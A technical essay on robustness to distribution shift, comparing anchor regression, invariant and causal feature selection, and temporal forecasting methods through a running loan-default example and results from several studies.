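In ordinary anchor regression, the root mean square of past shifts determines which future shifts the model withstands. The root mean square is a poor summary if shifts are small in most years but a few years bring a large shift of a different kind. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst fraction of environments.

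In one example with two features, the first feature shifts by +1 or −1 in 90% of environments, and the second shifts by +3 or −3 in the other 10%. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both, since 0.9 × 1² = 0.1 × 3², so ordinary anchor regression treats the two directions alike. It needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shift, and that setting also protects against shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never occur in the training data. The CVaR version covers the rare shift with γ = 1 if it averages over the worst tenth of environments.

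The example has two hidden causes with variance 1. Each feature equals one of them plus the shift and noise of variance 1, while the label is their sum plus separate noise. The features have no effect on the label, so a fully invariant rule ignores both. Solving the example gives these expected squared errors:

| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
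| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, worst tenth | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Full invariance (ignore both features) | 4.00 | 3.00 |

In both kinds of environment, full invariance does worse than either version of anchor regression, and the CVaR version does better than ordinary anchor regression with γ = 10. The CVaR version does better because it reduces the weight on the second feature, where large shifts occur, more than it reduces the weight on the first.

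The worst fraction of environments contains less data, so the CVaR estimates are noisier. If the shifts are normally distributed, ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ gives the same solution with less noise. Londschien also tested the CVaR version on New York taxi fares, training on about six million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering both γ and the fraction of environments in the tail average reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones without changing the mean error much.

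None of these adjustments protects against kinds of shift that don't appear in the training data. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) explains that a larger γ allows for stronger shifts only in directions estimated from the observed environments. If average income changed between the training years but average debt did not, no choice of γ prepares the model for a jump in debt.

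In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) worked out the best that any linear model can do in this situation, where many possible causal coefficients fit the training data but predict different outcomes under the new shift. They assume a limit on the size of the coefficients and minimise the highest risk over all those that fit the data.

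When the new shifts are large enough, the best model gives no weight to the directions in which they occur. When they are smaller, it uses part of the information in those directions, and as they approach zero it uses all of it. Discarding a feature is therefore right only in the directions where large shifts of an unfamiliar kind are expected. Even the best model's worst-case error grows in proportion to the squared size of these shifts, unless the training data determine the causal coefficients exactly.

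Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity, predicting each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and on cells with one of those three predictor genes disabled. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, anchor regression and a related method had the lowest errors. When the test data also included cells with a different predictor disabled, both did worse than least squares. Their own method did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the proportion of unfamiliar shifts.

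### Choosing without knowing the next shift

A defender of invariance can reply that nobody knows how large the next shift will be, so a guarantee that depends on its size is of little use. The largest test of anchor regression supports the premise that the size is unknown. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They trained models on mostly adult patients from up to six databases and predicted outcomes such as kidney function in databases left out of training.

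A well-chosen γ above 1 reduced a tree-based model's squared error in predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, by about 1% for four of the databases and about 3% for the most dissimilar one, from a Chinese children's hospital. Although these gains are small, for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match the same method without the extra penalty.

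However, γ was hard to choose. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and picked the γ that worked best on it, usually between 1 and 4. Those values are reasonable for a new database similar to the training ones but too low for the most dissimilar ones. For the linear model, the best γ was also about ten times smaller when the other penalties that shrink its coefficients were ten times stronger, so they could not set γ from knowledge of the shifts alone.

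Requiring full invariance still means choosing a value of γ, namely infinity. In the debt example, that value does better than least squares only if the shift is more than twice as large as in training. A bank may be able to judge whether the next shift will be that large even if it cannot predict its exact size.

An order in time can also narrow the range. Suppose a shift grows by the same amount every year and the bank trains on n years with equal numbers of loans. Next year's distance from the average of the training years is then (n + 1)/2 steps, while the mean squared distance of the training years themselves is (n² − 1)/12. To guard against next year's shift, the bank needs

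γ = 3(n + 1)/(n − 1).

With eight years of data, the required penalty γ is about 3.9 to guard against drift in the next year and about 13.8 for the fifth year ahead. Least squares uses γ = 1, which is too small even for the next year, but the required penalty is finite as long as the pace of drift does not increase.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lets the user specify the set of expected shifts, which need not be centred on the past average. This suits a trend that continues in one direction. The paper also shows that noise in the recorded anchor weakens the guarantee. If half of the variance in a single recorded anchor is noise, setting γ to 5 protects only against squared shifts up to three times the training average. The amount of noise generally cannot be determined from the features and label alone.

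Uncertainty about the link strength is also a weaker reason for discarding a feature than it first appears. In the loan model with μc = 1, suppose the bank's forecast of a is normally distributed with mean f and standard deviation s. Averaging over this uncertainty increases the variance of the occupation score from 1 to 1 + s², so the weight with the highest expected accuracy is

m = f/(1 + s²).

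If f and s are both 1, the best m is 0.5 and the expected accuracy is 89.0%, compared with 84.1% for income alone. In about 22% of possible years, the link would be below the break-even point for that weight, and the bank would have done better without the occupation score. A bank concerned with its average accuracy should still use the score at half weight. As s grows, the best weight shrinks towards zero, but it equals zero only when f does, that is, when the bank has no more reason to expect a positive link than a negative one.

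## Why models using all features often beat models using only causal ones

In the loan model, the occupation score can raise or lower next year's accuracy, depending on how much its link to default has changed. The loan model can't show which outcome is more common in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models restricted to causes of the label with models that used every available feature, on 16 prediction tasks with real data. They found no task in which the restricted model predicted better in new environments.

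### Sixteen prediction tasks

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. One is to predict from personal data whether somebody has diabetes, and others concern income, voting and deaths in hospital. Each dataset contains several environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some environments and tested them on others.

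They sorted the features by hand, with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. For diabetes, the causal features included sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. Obesity is one example, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Five tasks also had anti-causal features, which are effects of the label, such as hypertension and stroke in the diabetes task.

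| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

An IRM model may do badly because training failed to find the invariant features. Sorting the features by hand rules out this explanation, because the model receives only the causes. If the chosen causes really are invariant, comparing this model with one that uses all features therefore measures how much the discarded features contribute to accuracy.

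For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained neural networks and tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They also used several methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they added IRM and four other methods based on causal ideas. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

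In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features did better than those using only the causal features in all 16 tasks, again within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

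The gap varied widely across tasks. For diabetes and unemployment, accuracies in the new environments differed by only about one percentage point, even counting a model that gives everyone the same label. For income, they differed by as much as 20 points. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reused eight of the tasks and the same feature sets. Its XGBoost models averaged 69.9% accuracy in new environments with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features.

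Adding the arguably causal features to the model closes almost all of that seven-point gap. Much of the headline result therefore comes from a strict definition of "causal" that leaves out obesity and exercise when predicting diabetes. There is weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. Models given only the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones.

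In seven tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that models lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment when they used all features than when they used only causal ones. If causes were more stable predictors, we would expect the opposite. The causal features led to a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the models using them just predicted the majority label. The drop with arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features in 15 tasks.

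None of the methods based on causal ideas did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes usually found none, and invariant causal prediction found a cause in only one of the six tasks it ran on. Another algorithm listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether sorting some features wrongly could explain the result. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Some subsets beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the label, so the exception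 does not support using only causal features.

As a partial explanation, Nastl and Hardt observe that if environments are positive reweightings of one another (the same cases in different proportions), the most accurate classifier for one is also the most accurate for the rest. This holds if the proportions depend only on the features, which is covariate shift, but can fail if they also depend on the label. For example, the recession that raised a low-income applicant's risk of default from 33% to 57% reversed the best prediction, even though both years contained the same kinds of borrower.

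The extra features carried information about the label that the causal features lacked, and changes in how the extra features related to the label did not reduce accuracy enough to cancel that benefit.

### Missing causes and their proxies

A bank that records income but not savings lacks one cause of default. If occupation indicates who is likely to have savings, it can replace part of the missing information, even if occupation itself has no effect on repayment. Zuo and Wang work this out in a small model:

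- Y = C1 + C2 + noise
- X = C1 − C2 + noise

C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. C1 and C2 both cause the label Y, but the data contain only C2 and X. X has no effect on Y, but it is a proxy for C1.

Without X, the best prediction of Y is C2. This prediction leaves out C1 and the noise in Y, so its expected squared error is 2. With X, adding C2 to X cancels C2 and leaves C1 plus noise. Half the variance of this sum comes from C1, so the best estimate of C1 is (X + C2)/2. That estimate has an expected squared error of 0.5, and the noise in Y adds 1, so the expected squared error in predicting Y is 1.5.

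Now suppose both models have learned their weights from unshifted data and face a new environment.

| Change in the new environment | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| Variance of C2 rises by δ² | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise in X rises by δ² | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

If the mean of C1 shifts, the model without X misses the whole change. X shifts by the same amount as C1, so the model with X captures half the change, and the shift adds only a quarter as much squared error. X helps more as this shift grows. Extra noise in X makes it less useful, because the model responds to the noise as if C1 had changed. X stops helping at δ² = 2, when its noise has three times its original variance.

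Requiring invariance would not help in the second row. When the mean of C1 differs between environments, so does the average Y for a given C2, whether or not X is also given. No set of observed features is invariant, so a method that requires invariance can only predict the average label from training. Its error is 3 + δ², which is higher than the error from using C2 alone.

In the example, the non-causal feature X helps only because the cause C1 is unobserved. A symptom of a disease, however, would help predict the disease even if the data included every risk factor, because the symptom also reflects the chance factors that made one patient ill and not another with the same risk factors. The gain from anti-causal features in Nastl and Hardt's tasks may therefore be unrelated to missing causes.

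### Choosing features from unlabelled data

In the table, the bank should keep X in every row except the last, and there only while the extra noise is small. Zuo and Wang propose a way to make this choice separately for each new environment, using its features but not its labels. Their method works in four steps:

1. Fit one model for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
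2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their means, variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that takes the summary and selects a model, or a weighted average of models, so that the average error over the training environments is as low as possible.
4. In the new environment, compute the same summary from unlabelled cases and apply the rule.

The method can work because different shifts often change the distribution of the features in different ways. In the example, extra noise in X raises the variance of X and weakens its correlation with C2, while a shift in the mean of C1 moves the mean of X. The training environments must include some in which the proxy became unreliable, or the rule cannot learn when to drop it.

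In simulations of the example, selecting features gave an average squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for always dropping it. The advantage depends on having enough data. When Zuo and Wang increased the standard deviation of the noise in the training labels from 1 to 10 and provided only five cases per environment, selection did worse than always keeping X, with an error of 3.96 compared with 3.34.

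The researchers also compared selection with a more flexible "contextual" model, whose weight on every feature can vary with the summary. It had a lower error of 1.81 in the original simulation. When they added eight irrelevant features, its error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for selection. The flexible model has more weights to learn, and it must extrapolate when the new shift is larger than any in training.

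The tests on real data used hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment, and personal incomes in the 2018 American Community Survey, with each state as an environment.

| Method | Bike rentals, squared error | Log income, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Least squares on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
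| Feature selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual model | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bike data, invariant causal prediction found no set of weather features with a stable relation to rentals, so it predicted the same average for every hour. Selection had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual model had 13% less. On the income data, the differences between the methods are tiny compared with the variation between groups of states. The contextual model's error there almost doubled when a fixed summary replaced the learned one, mostly because of Alaska, whose features are unlike those of the other states.

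Two different shifts can change the unlabelled features in the same way. In the example, suppose noise of variance 4 enters either C1 or X. In both cases the variance of X rises from 3 to 7, and nothing else about the joint distribution of C2 and X changes. If the noise entered C1, X has become more informative, and the errors are 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If it entered X directly, the errors are 2 without X and 2.5 with it. No rule based on unlabelled features can be right in both cases, however much data it has, and this limit also applies to the contextual model.

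The bank could still choose sensibly by comparing expected errors. Dropping X adds 3.5 to the error if the noise came through C1, while keeping X adds 0.5 if it did not. Keeping X therefore gives the lower expected error if the chance that the noise came through C1 is above one in eight. To judge that chance, the bank needs knowledge from outside the data, such as whether the source of X has recently changed how it records information.

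### Hidden causes that differ between environments

Reddy and colleagues argue that environments often differ in the distribution of a hidden confounder, which affects both the features and the label. In one of their examples, a state's economic policies can influence both a household's circumstances and whether it receives food stamps. A difference in the confounder's distribution can change the features, the label and the relation between them at once, so methods that assume one of these stays fixed are no longer justified.

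In the simplest example, Y rises with X inside every environment but falls with X in the pooled data, because environments with high X have a hidden cause that lowers Y. In a simulation of this, ordinary regression on X learned the wrong sign, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment recovered the right sign, and adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

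The theory uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let F be the features that a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Reddy and colleagues split the information that the prediction carries about the label into several parts:

If a classifier computes its prediction Ŷ from features F, the information Ŷ carries about the label Y across environments E is I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F)] + ½[I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y)] − I(F; Y | Ŷ). The first term is the information the features give about the label within environments. The first bracket measures how much conditioning on the features reduces the dependence between label and environment, and the second measures how much conditioning on the label reduces the dependence between features and environment. The last term is the information about the label that is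 in the features but missing from the prediction. Adding other features to the causal ones cannot lower the first term and may raise it, so a model using all features can predict better if that gain exceeds any loss from the other terms.

I(F; Y | E) is the information that the features carry about the label within an environment. The last term is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. The first bracket compares how much label frequencies differ between environments with concept shift, which is how much the label still depends on the environment once the features are known. The second bracket makes the same comparison with the features and the label swapped. The two brackets always have the same value because the formula averages two equivalent ways of writing I(F; Y).

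This identity is correct, and it shows why forcing F to look alike in every environment can be costly. Reducing I(F; E) may also reduce the information in the prediction. But Reddy and colleagues go further. They argue that when a hidden cause affects both features and label, and the features cause the label or the label causes the features, the brackets cancel out:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) − I(F; Y | Ŷ).

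From this they conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment. The proof requires one bracket to be at least zero and the other at most zero. The brackets are equal, so both must be zero, which a hidden cause does not guarantee. Suppose one region has only clerks, who all default, and another of equal size has only teachers, who all repay. In the pooled data, occupation predicts the outcome perfectly and so provides one bit of information about it. Within each region, occupation is constant and provides no information, so the simplified formula gives zero.

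Even when the simplified formula holds, the information may not be usable in a new environment. I(F; Y | E) measures how much the features would help someone predict the label if they already knew how the two were related in that environment. In the coin-toss history of the loan model, the occupation score carries plenty of information within every year, but a bank that must choose its rule before the year begins cannot use it.

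Reddy and colleagues also argue that adding proxies reduces concept shift, but this holds only if the environments differ in the hidden cause and not in the proxy. In Zuo and Wang's example, if only the noise in X changes, the relation between C2 and Y is stable, and adding X introduces concept shift.

Their measurements on real data are hard to interpret. They report concept shift of between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets, but these estimates cannot be right because a two-class label can carry at most one bit. Finding several kinds of shift together would also not prove hidden confounding, since a change in how the label is produced could have the same effect.

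The next table gives a more useful measure, the average accuracy of five untuned methods over five random choices of settings. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group of training cases, and VREx penalises differences in loss between training environments.

| Method | Training environments, all features | New environments, causal features | New environments, arguably causal | New environments, all features |
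|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For three of the five methods, models using all features did slightly worse in new environments than models using only the arguably causal ones. The advantage of all features over the arguably causal set is therefore small and depends on the method, but models using all features beat those using the strictly causal set for every method.

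IRM's low score is weak evidence about the value of the features it is meant to discard. In new environments, it was 8.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network with all features, and 8.5 points less accurate with only the causal features, where it had much less to discard. It also did far worse in the training environments in both cases, so poor training is a more likely reason than lost information, particularly since the settings were random. The slides for the same work's 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen* by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, give higher averages in new environments for the ordinary network (80.9%) and Group DRO (79.6%), but IRM remains far behind at 65.5%.

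Invariance may still be useful when there are hidden confounders. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, define a stronger form of invariance for this setting and report that a method based on it generalises well compared with ERM. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) follows the approach that Reddy and colleagues favour, and trains a separate expert model for each value of the hidden confounder. As Reddy and colleagues point out, this method assumes that any value present in the new environment also occurred in training.

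### Tests that leave the correlations intact

Defenders of causal features can also question the tests. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of Nastl and Hardt's tasks with the largest gaps: income, voting and public health coverage. In Nastl and Hardt's own published plots, many of the features with the largest concept shift were ones they had classified as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the other features showed little or no concept shift.

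If causal features have unstable links to the label and non-causal ones have stable links, a model using all features should be expected to win. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were wrongly sorted into causal and non-causal or there were unmeasured confounders. The tasks would then be cases where the assumptions behind causal prediction failed, so they would not show that it fails when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to be met in data of this kind. A bank has to work with the features it has, so in practice this agreement matters more than the dispute over sorting.

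The plots do not establish which features are invariant, because they show one value for each feature, and a feature can belong to an invariant set without having a stable link to the target by itself. The claim that non-causal links were stable also fits poorly with the two tasks in which models using only anti-causal features did extremely badly in new environments.

To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

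y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the "causal" feature, r is a list of "non-causal" ones and b·r is their weighted sum. They trained linear models with s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all features had the lower error. When s became −1, the model with only x did.

Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the squares of the weights in b add up to B. The model with only x then has an expected squared error of 1 + B in both tests. The model with all features has an error of 1 if the link holds and 1 + 4B if it reverses. The experiment does not show that causes are safer than other features, because the features in r enter the equation that produces y and so are causes too. The mechanism itself changes at test time, so the experiment is better described as comparing stable and unstable links.

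In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive a theoretical condition under which a benchmark can reveal whether a model has learned causal features: the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new environment, or become weak enough relative to the noise. They also show that benchmarks with such a reversal lack "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models that score higher in the training environments also score higher in new ones.

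To illustrate the connection with the loan model, suppose three banks give the occupation score weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 relative to income, and the score's link strength was 1 in training.

| Weight on occupation | Training accuracy | New environment, link strength 0.8 | New environment, link strength −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 50.0% |

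When the link strength falls to 0.8, the model that uses occupation still beats the one that ignores it, as it did in training. A benchmark with this kind of drift therefore can't show a benefit from ignoring occupation. When the link reverses, the model that ignores occupation does better.

Zuo and Wang report that *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that many benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts do not disrupt the correlations that ERM exploits. Independent evidence also supports the idea that benchmarks have been narrow. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites measurements from the work on NICO++, an image benchmark, which found that earlier datasets covered only a small range of covariate and concept shift.

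The choice of environments matters even in Colored MNIST, the usual example of a correlation that reverses at test time. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results with each environment in turn as the test environment. Standard methods did well on the two in which colour usually matches the label but failed badly on the reversed one. An average over test environments can hide this failure, which invariant methods are meant to prevent. When the researchers added a second reversed environment, the worst result moved much closer to the typical one, because training then included a reversed environment.

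Testing a method on benchmarks where non-causal correlations break makes sense if the aim is to find out whether it has identified causes. But a bank choosing features for next year needs to know how often those correlations reverse in ordinary use, and discarding every benchmark in which they hold would guarantee a result in favour of invariance. Nastl and Hardt's tasks, which were not designed to favour either side, are some evidence that large reversals are uncommon in tabular data. They are weaker evidence about drift, because few of these comparisons treat it as a sequence in time.

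### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations are compatible. Extra features add information when some causes are missing, and they do little harm when shifts are mild. The observed causes are less stable than theory suggests if hidden confounding differs between environments. But the explanations make different predictions, so a researcher with labelled data from every environment could test them.

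| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies replace missing causes | The benefit of a proxy shrinks once the data include the cause it stands for | Record the missing cause for a sample of cases and refit both models |
| The hidden causes differ between environments | The relation between the observed causes and the label moves, and a good proxy reduces the movement | Fit each set of features separately in every environment and compare the fitted relations |
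| The tests leave correlations intact | The full model falls behind once the non-causal links weaken or reverse enough | Resample the test data to weaken those links in stages |

Zuo and Wang's example gives exact figures for the second test. If the mean of C1 moves by δ, the average Y moves by δ for a given C2, but by only δ/2 for a given C2 and X. If the noise in X changes instead, the relation between C2 and Y stays the same, but the best weight on X changes. Labels also distinguish the two shifts that look the same in unlabelled data. Adding noise of variance 4 to C1 raises the variance of Y for a given C2 from 2 to 6, while adding it to X leaves that variance at 2.

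Grunenwald and colleagues did something similar to the third test when they resampled biographies to reverse the correlation between gender and profession. A complete reversal only confirms that the full model can lose. It would be more informative to find the smallest change in the correlation at which it loses and compare that with the largest change between any two real environments.

Existing results partly explain this. On the bike data, no set of weather features passed the test for invariance, as one would expect if unrecorded causes of demand differ from day to day. In the income data, the shifts appear to be mild. When Zuo and Wang used cross-validation to choose the strength of anchor regression's penalty, they got γ = 0.5 every time. This value protects less against differences between states than least squares does, so guarding against those differences did not help in the states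 held out for validation.

No study has yet measured a missing cause in these tasks and checked whether the benefit of the other features disappears. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical problems in which causal methods may do better than they did in the 16 tasks. One is predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system. Such a change can alter how staff record a measurement without altering the patient's condition, much like extra noise in X. Dropping a proxy can improve accuracy under this kind of shift.

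## Forecasting how the link will change

A bank with several years of loan records can estimate the occupation score's link strength in each year and extend the trend. Suppose the strength was 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in the last three years, and the other parameters of the loan model are 1. A straight line through these values forecasts 0.4. If the trend holds, a bank that weights the score by this forecast classifies 85.9% of next year's loans correctly. Using last year's strength instead gives 85.6%, using the three-year average gives 84.9%, and using income alone gives 84.1%.

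The forecast is only slightly more accurate than last year's weight because slow drift changes the link little in one year. The difference grows if the bank can't retrain for a while. After five more years on the same trend, the link strength is −0.4. The old weight of 0.6 then gives 74.3% accuracy, while a correct forecast still gives 85.9%.

Most models don't have such a list of link strengths to extend. A neural network must first extract the features from raw data, and it may have billions of weights. Researchers have tried forecasting the features, the weights of the final classifier, and the weights of the whole network.

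### Invariant methods on gradual change

Forecasting is needed only if invariant methods cope poorly with drift. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Wild-Time* on yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. They chose only data that change gradually and on which models lose accuracy over time. Across 13 methods, performance fell by an average of 20% between the training years and later ones. IRM and the other invariant methods did "not show substantial improvements" over ERM.

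The phrase "neural network attack" in paper titles is a clear example of a dynamic feature. It was at first typical of computer security papers and gradually became more common in machine learning.

Yao and colleagues formed IRM's environments from overlapping windows of time, so with windows three periods long, neighbouring environments share two of their three periods. Environments this similar make non-invariant features hard to identify, so the result may partly reflect IRM's failure to identify them. But Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, later also found IRM less accurate than ERM on six of seven time-ordered datasets. IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 72.7%. The exception was the yearbook portraits dataset, where IRM scored 94.5% and ERM 88.5%.

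### How MISTS works

MISTS, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, combines an autoencoder with a classifier that changes over time. An autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and learns by trying to reconstruct the input from it. MISTS computes two representations, zc for what stays the same and zt for what changes:

1. An encoder network extracts features from the input.
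2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it, computes zc from the inputs of the training periods.
3. A separate recurrent network computes zt from the current input and the dynamic representations of earlier periods.
4. A decoder reconstructs the input from zc and zt together.
5. Another network predicts zt from the earlier periods alone, and a penalty pulls the zt computed from the input towards this prediction.
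6. A further recurrent network predicts the weights of a linear classifier from its weights in earlier periods. The classifier then predicts the label from zc and zt.

Steps 5 and 6 use the order of the periods. They favour dynamic features and classifier weights that follow a predictable path.

Nothing in these steps keeps the two representations apart. For a yearbook portrait, zt could record the shape of the face as well as the hairstyle, and the decoder would reconstruct the picture equally well. MISTS therefore adds a term to the quantity it maximises:

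β·[I(zc; x) + I(zt; x) − I(zt; zc)].

I is mutual information, x is the input and β sets the strength of the term. The first two parts reward each representation for keeping information about the input, and the last penalises overlap between them.

This penalty does not fit well with the two-feature model that Xie and colleagues use to justify the method. In that model, both features reflect the label, repayment, so they share information. With all parameters at 1, the income and occupation scores have a correlation of 0.5. They would share no information only if at least one of them carried no information about repayment. A strong enough penalty would therefore push one representation to lose its information about the label.

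At test time, MISTS computes zt from the new input, so it forecasts only the classifier. For later periods, it predicts each set of classifier weights from the earlier ones.

The paper calls zc invariant, but "static" is more accurate, because the method assumes only that zc describes something constant about the inputs. The method allows the relation between zc and the label to change. If that relation never changed, a classifier based on zc alone would not need to adapt.

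Xie and colleagues compare MISTS with two earlier forecasting methods. LSSAE also separates static from dynamic features and adapts its classifier over time, but the classifier uses only the static features. DRAIN treats the network's weights as a sequence and uses a recurrent model to generate the weights for the next period, without separating features.

### Results on seven datasets

Xie and colleagues trained each method on the first half of every series, used the next sixth to choose settings, and tested on the last third. Circle, Sine and Sine-C are synthetic series of points, and only Sine-C has labels that reverse partway through. The electricity task is to predict the time of day from power supply records. The table gives average accuracy over the test periods.

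| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DRAIN | LSSAE | MISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 49.3% | 53.6% | 54.5% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Sine | 62.7% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Sine-C | 62.3% | 59.4% | 71.0% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Electricity | 70.8% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| Rotated digits | 41.6% | 40.2% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| Portraits | 87.9% | 87.2% | not run | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| Traffic camera | 61.2% | 63.8% | not run | 68.8% | 70.2% |
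| Average | 62.3% | 62.4% | – | 67.0% | 69.9% |

IRM and ERM are about equally accurate on average, and the forecasting methods are clearly better. Much of the improvement comes from datasets with an artificial pattern. MISTS beats LSSAE by 2.9 points on average, but more than four fifths of that lead comes from two of these datasets, Sine and Sine-C. MISTS beats ERM by only 0.6 points on the electricity data and 1.3 points on the portraits, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The traffic camera data is the only natural dataset with a large gain.

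Scores for the same method also differ between papers. LSSAE scored 63.5% on Circle here but 73.8% in He and colleagues' experiments. That difference is more than three times MISTS's average lead over LSSAE.

### Features that indicate the label and features that give context

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, helps explain the gain on rotated digits:

| Version | Accuracy on rotated digits |
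|---|---|
| Full MISTS | 47.5% |
| Without dynamic features | 45.7% |
| Without the adaptive classifier | 42.1% |
| Dynamic features alone, with the adaptive classifier | 10.2% |
| ERM | 41.6% |

MISTS is 5.9 points more accurate than ERM. Static features alone with an adaptive classifier give a 4.1-point gain over ERM, while static and dynamic features with a fixed classifier give only 0.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from adapting the classifier. Adding dynamic features to the adaptive classifier raises accuracy by another 1.8 points, but scores vary by more than a point between runs. Xie and colleagues did not test static features with a fixed classifier, so the ablation does not show exactly how much each part contributes.

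Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, and the dynamic features alone do no better. The penalty on overlap is not the main reason, because these features reach only 11.4% accuracy without the mutual-information terms. A more likely explanation is that they record the rotation of the image, which helps a model read a digit but doesn't make any particular digit more likely.

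A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A classifier can't tell the two digits apart from the loop's position (top or bottom) or the image's orientation (upright or upside down) alone, but it can from both together. The orientation is context that determines which digit the loop's position indicates.

Some dynamic features correlate with the label within a single environment, and the theorem behind MISTS concerns these features. In the loan model, for example, the occupation score alone gives 84.1% accuracy when its link strength is 1. Rotation in the rotated digits is not such a feature, because every image from one period has the same rotation. It adds nothing to a classifier already suited to that period and helps only in choosing the right classifier when the period changes.

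The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the recorded income score equals the applicant's true score plus the price level, which is the same for everybody in a given year. The price level is unrelated to who will default, but the cut-off for approving loans has to rise with it. If the cut-off is one unit too low, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 73.9%.

Context can even help a model construct an invariant feature. Income minus the price level has the same relation to repayment every year, and a digit's shape has the same relation to its label once a model has turned the digit upright. The result on rotated digits is therefore weak evidence against invariant features. It shows that networks have difficulty correcting for angles that were not in the training data.

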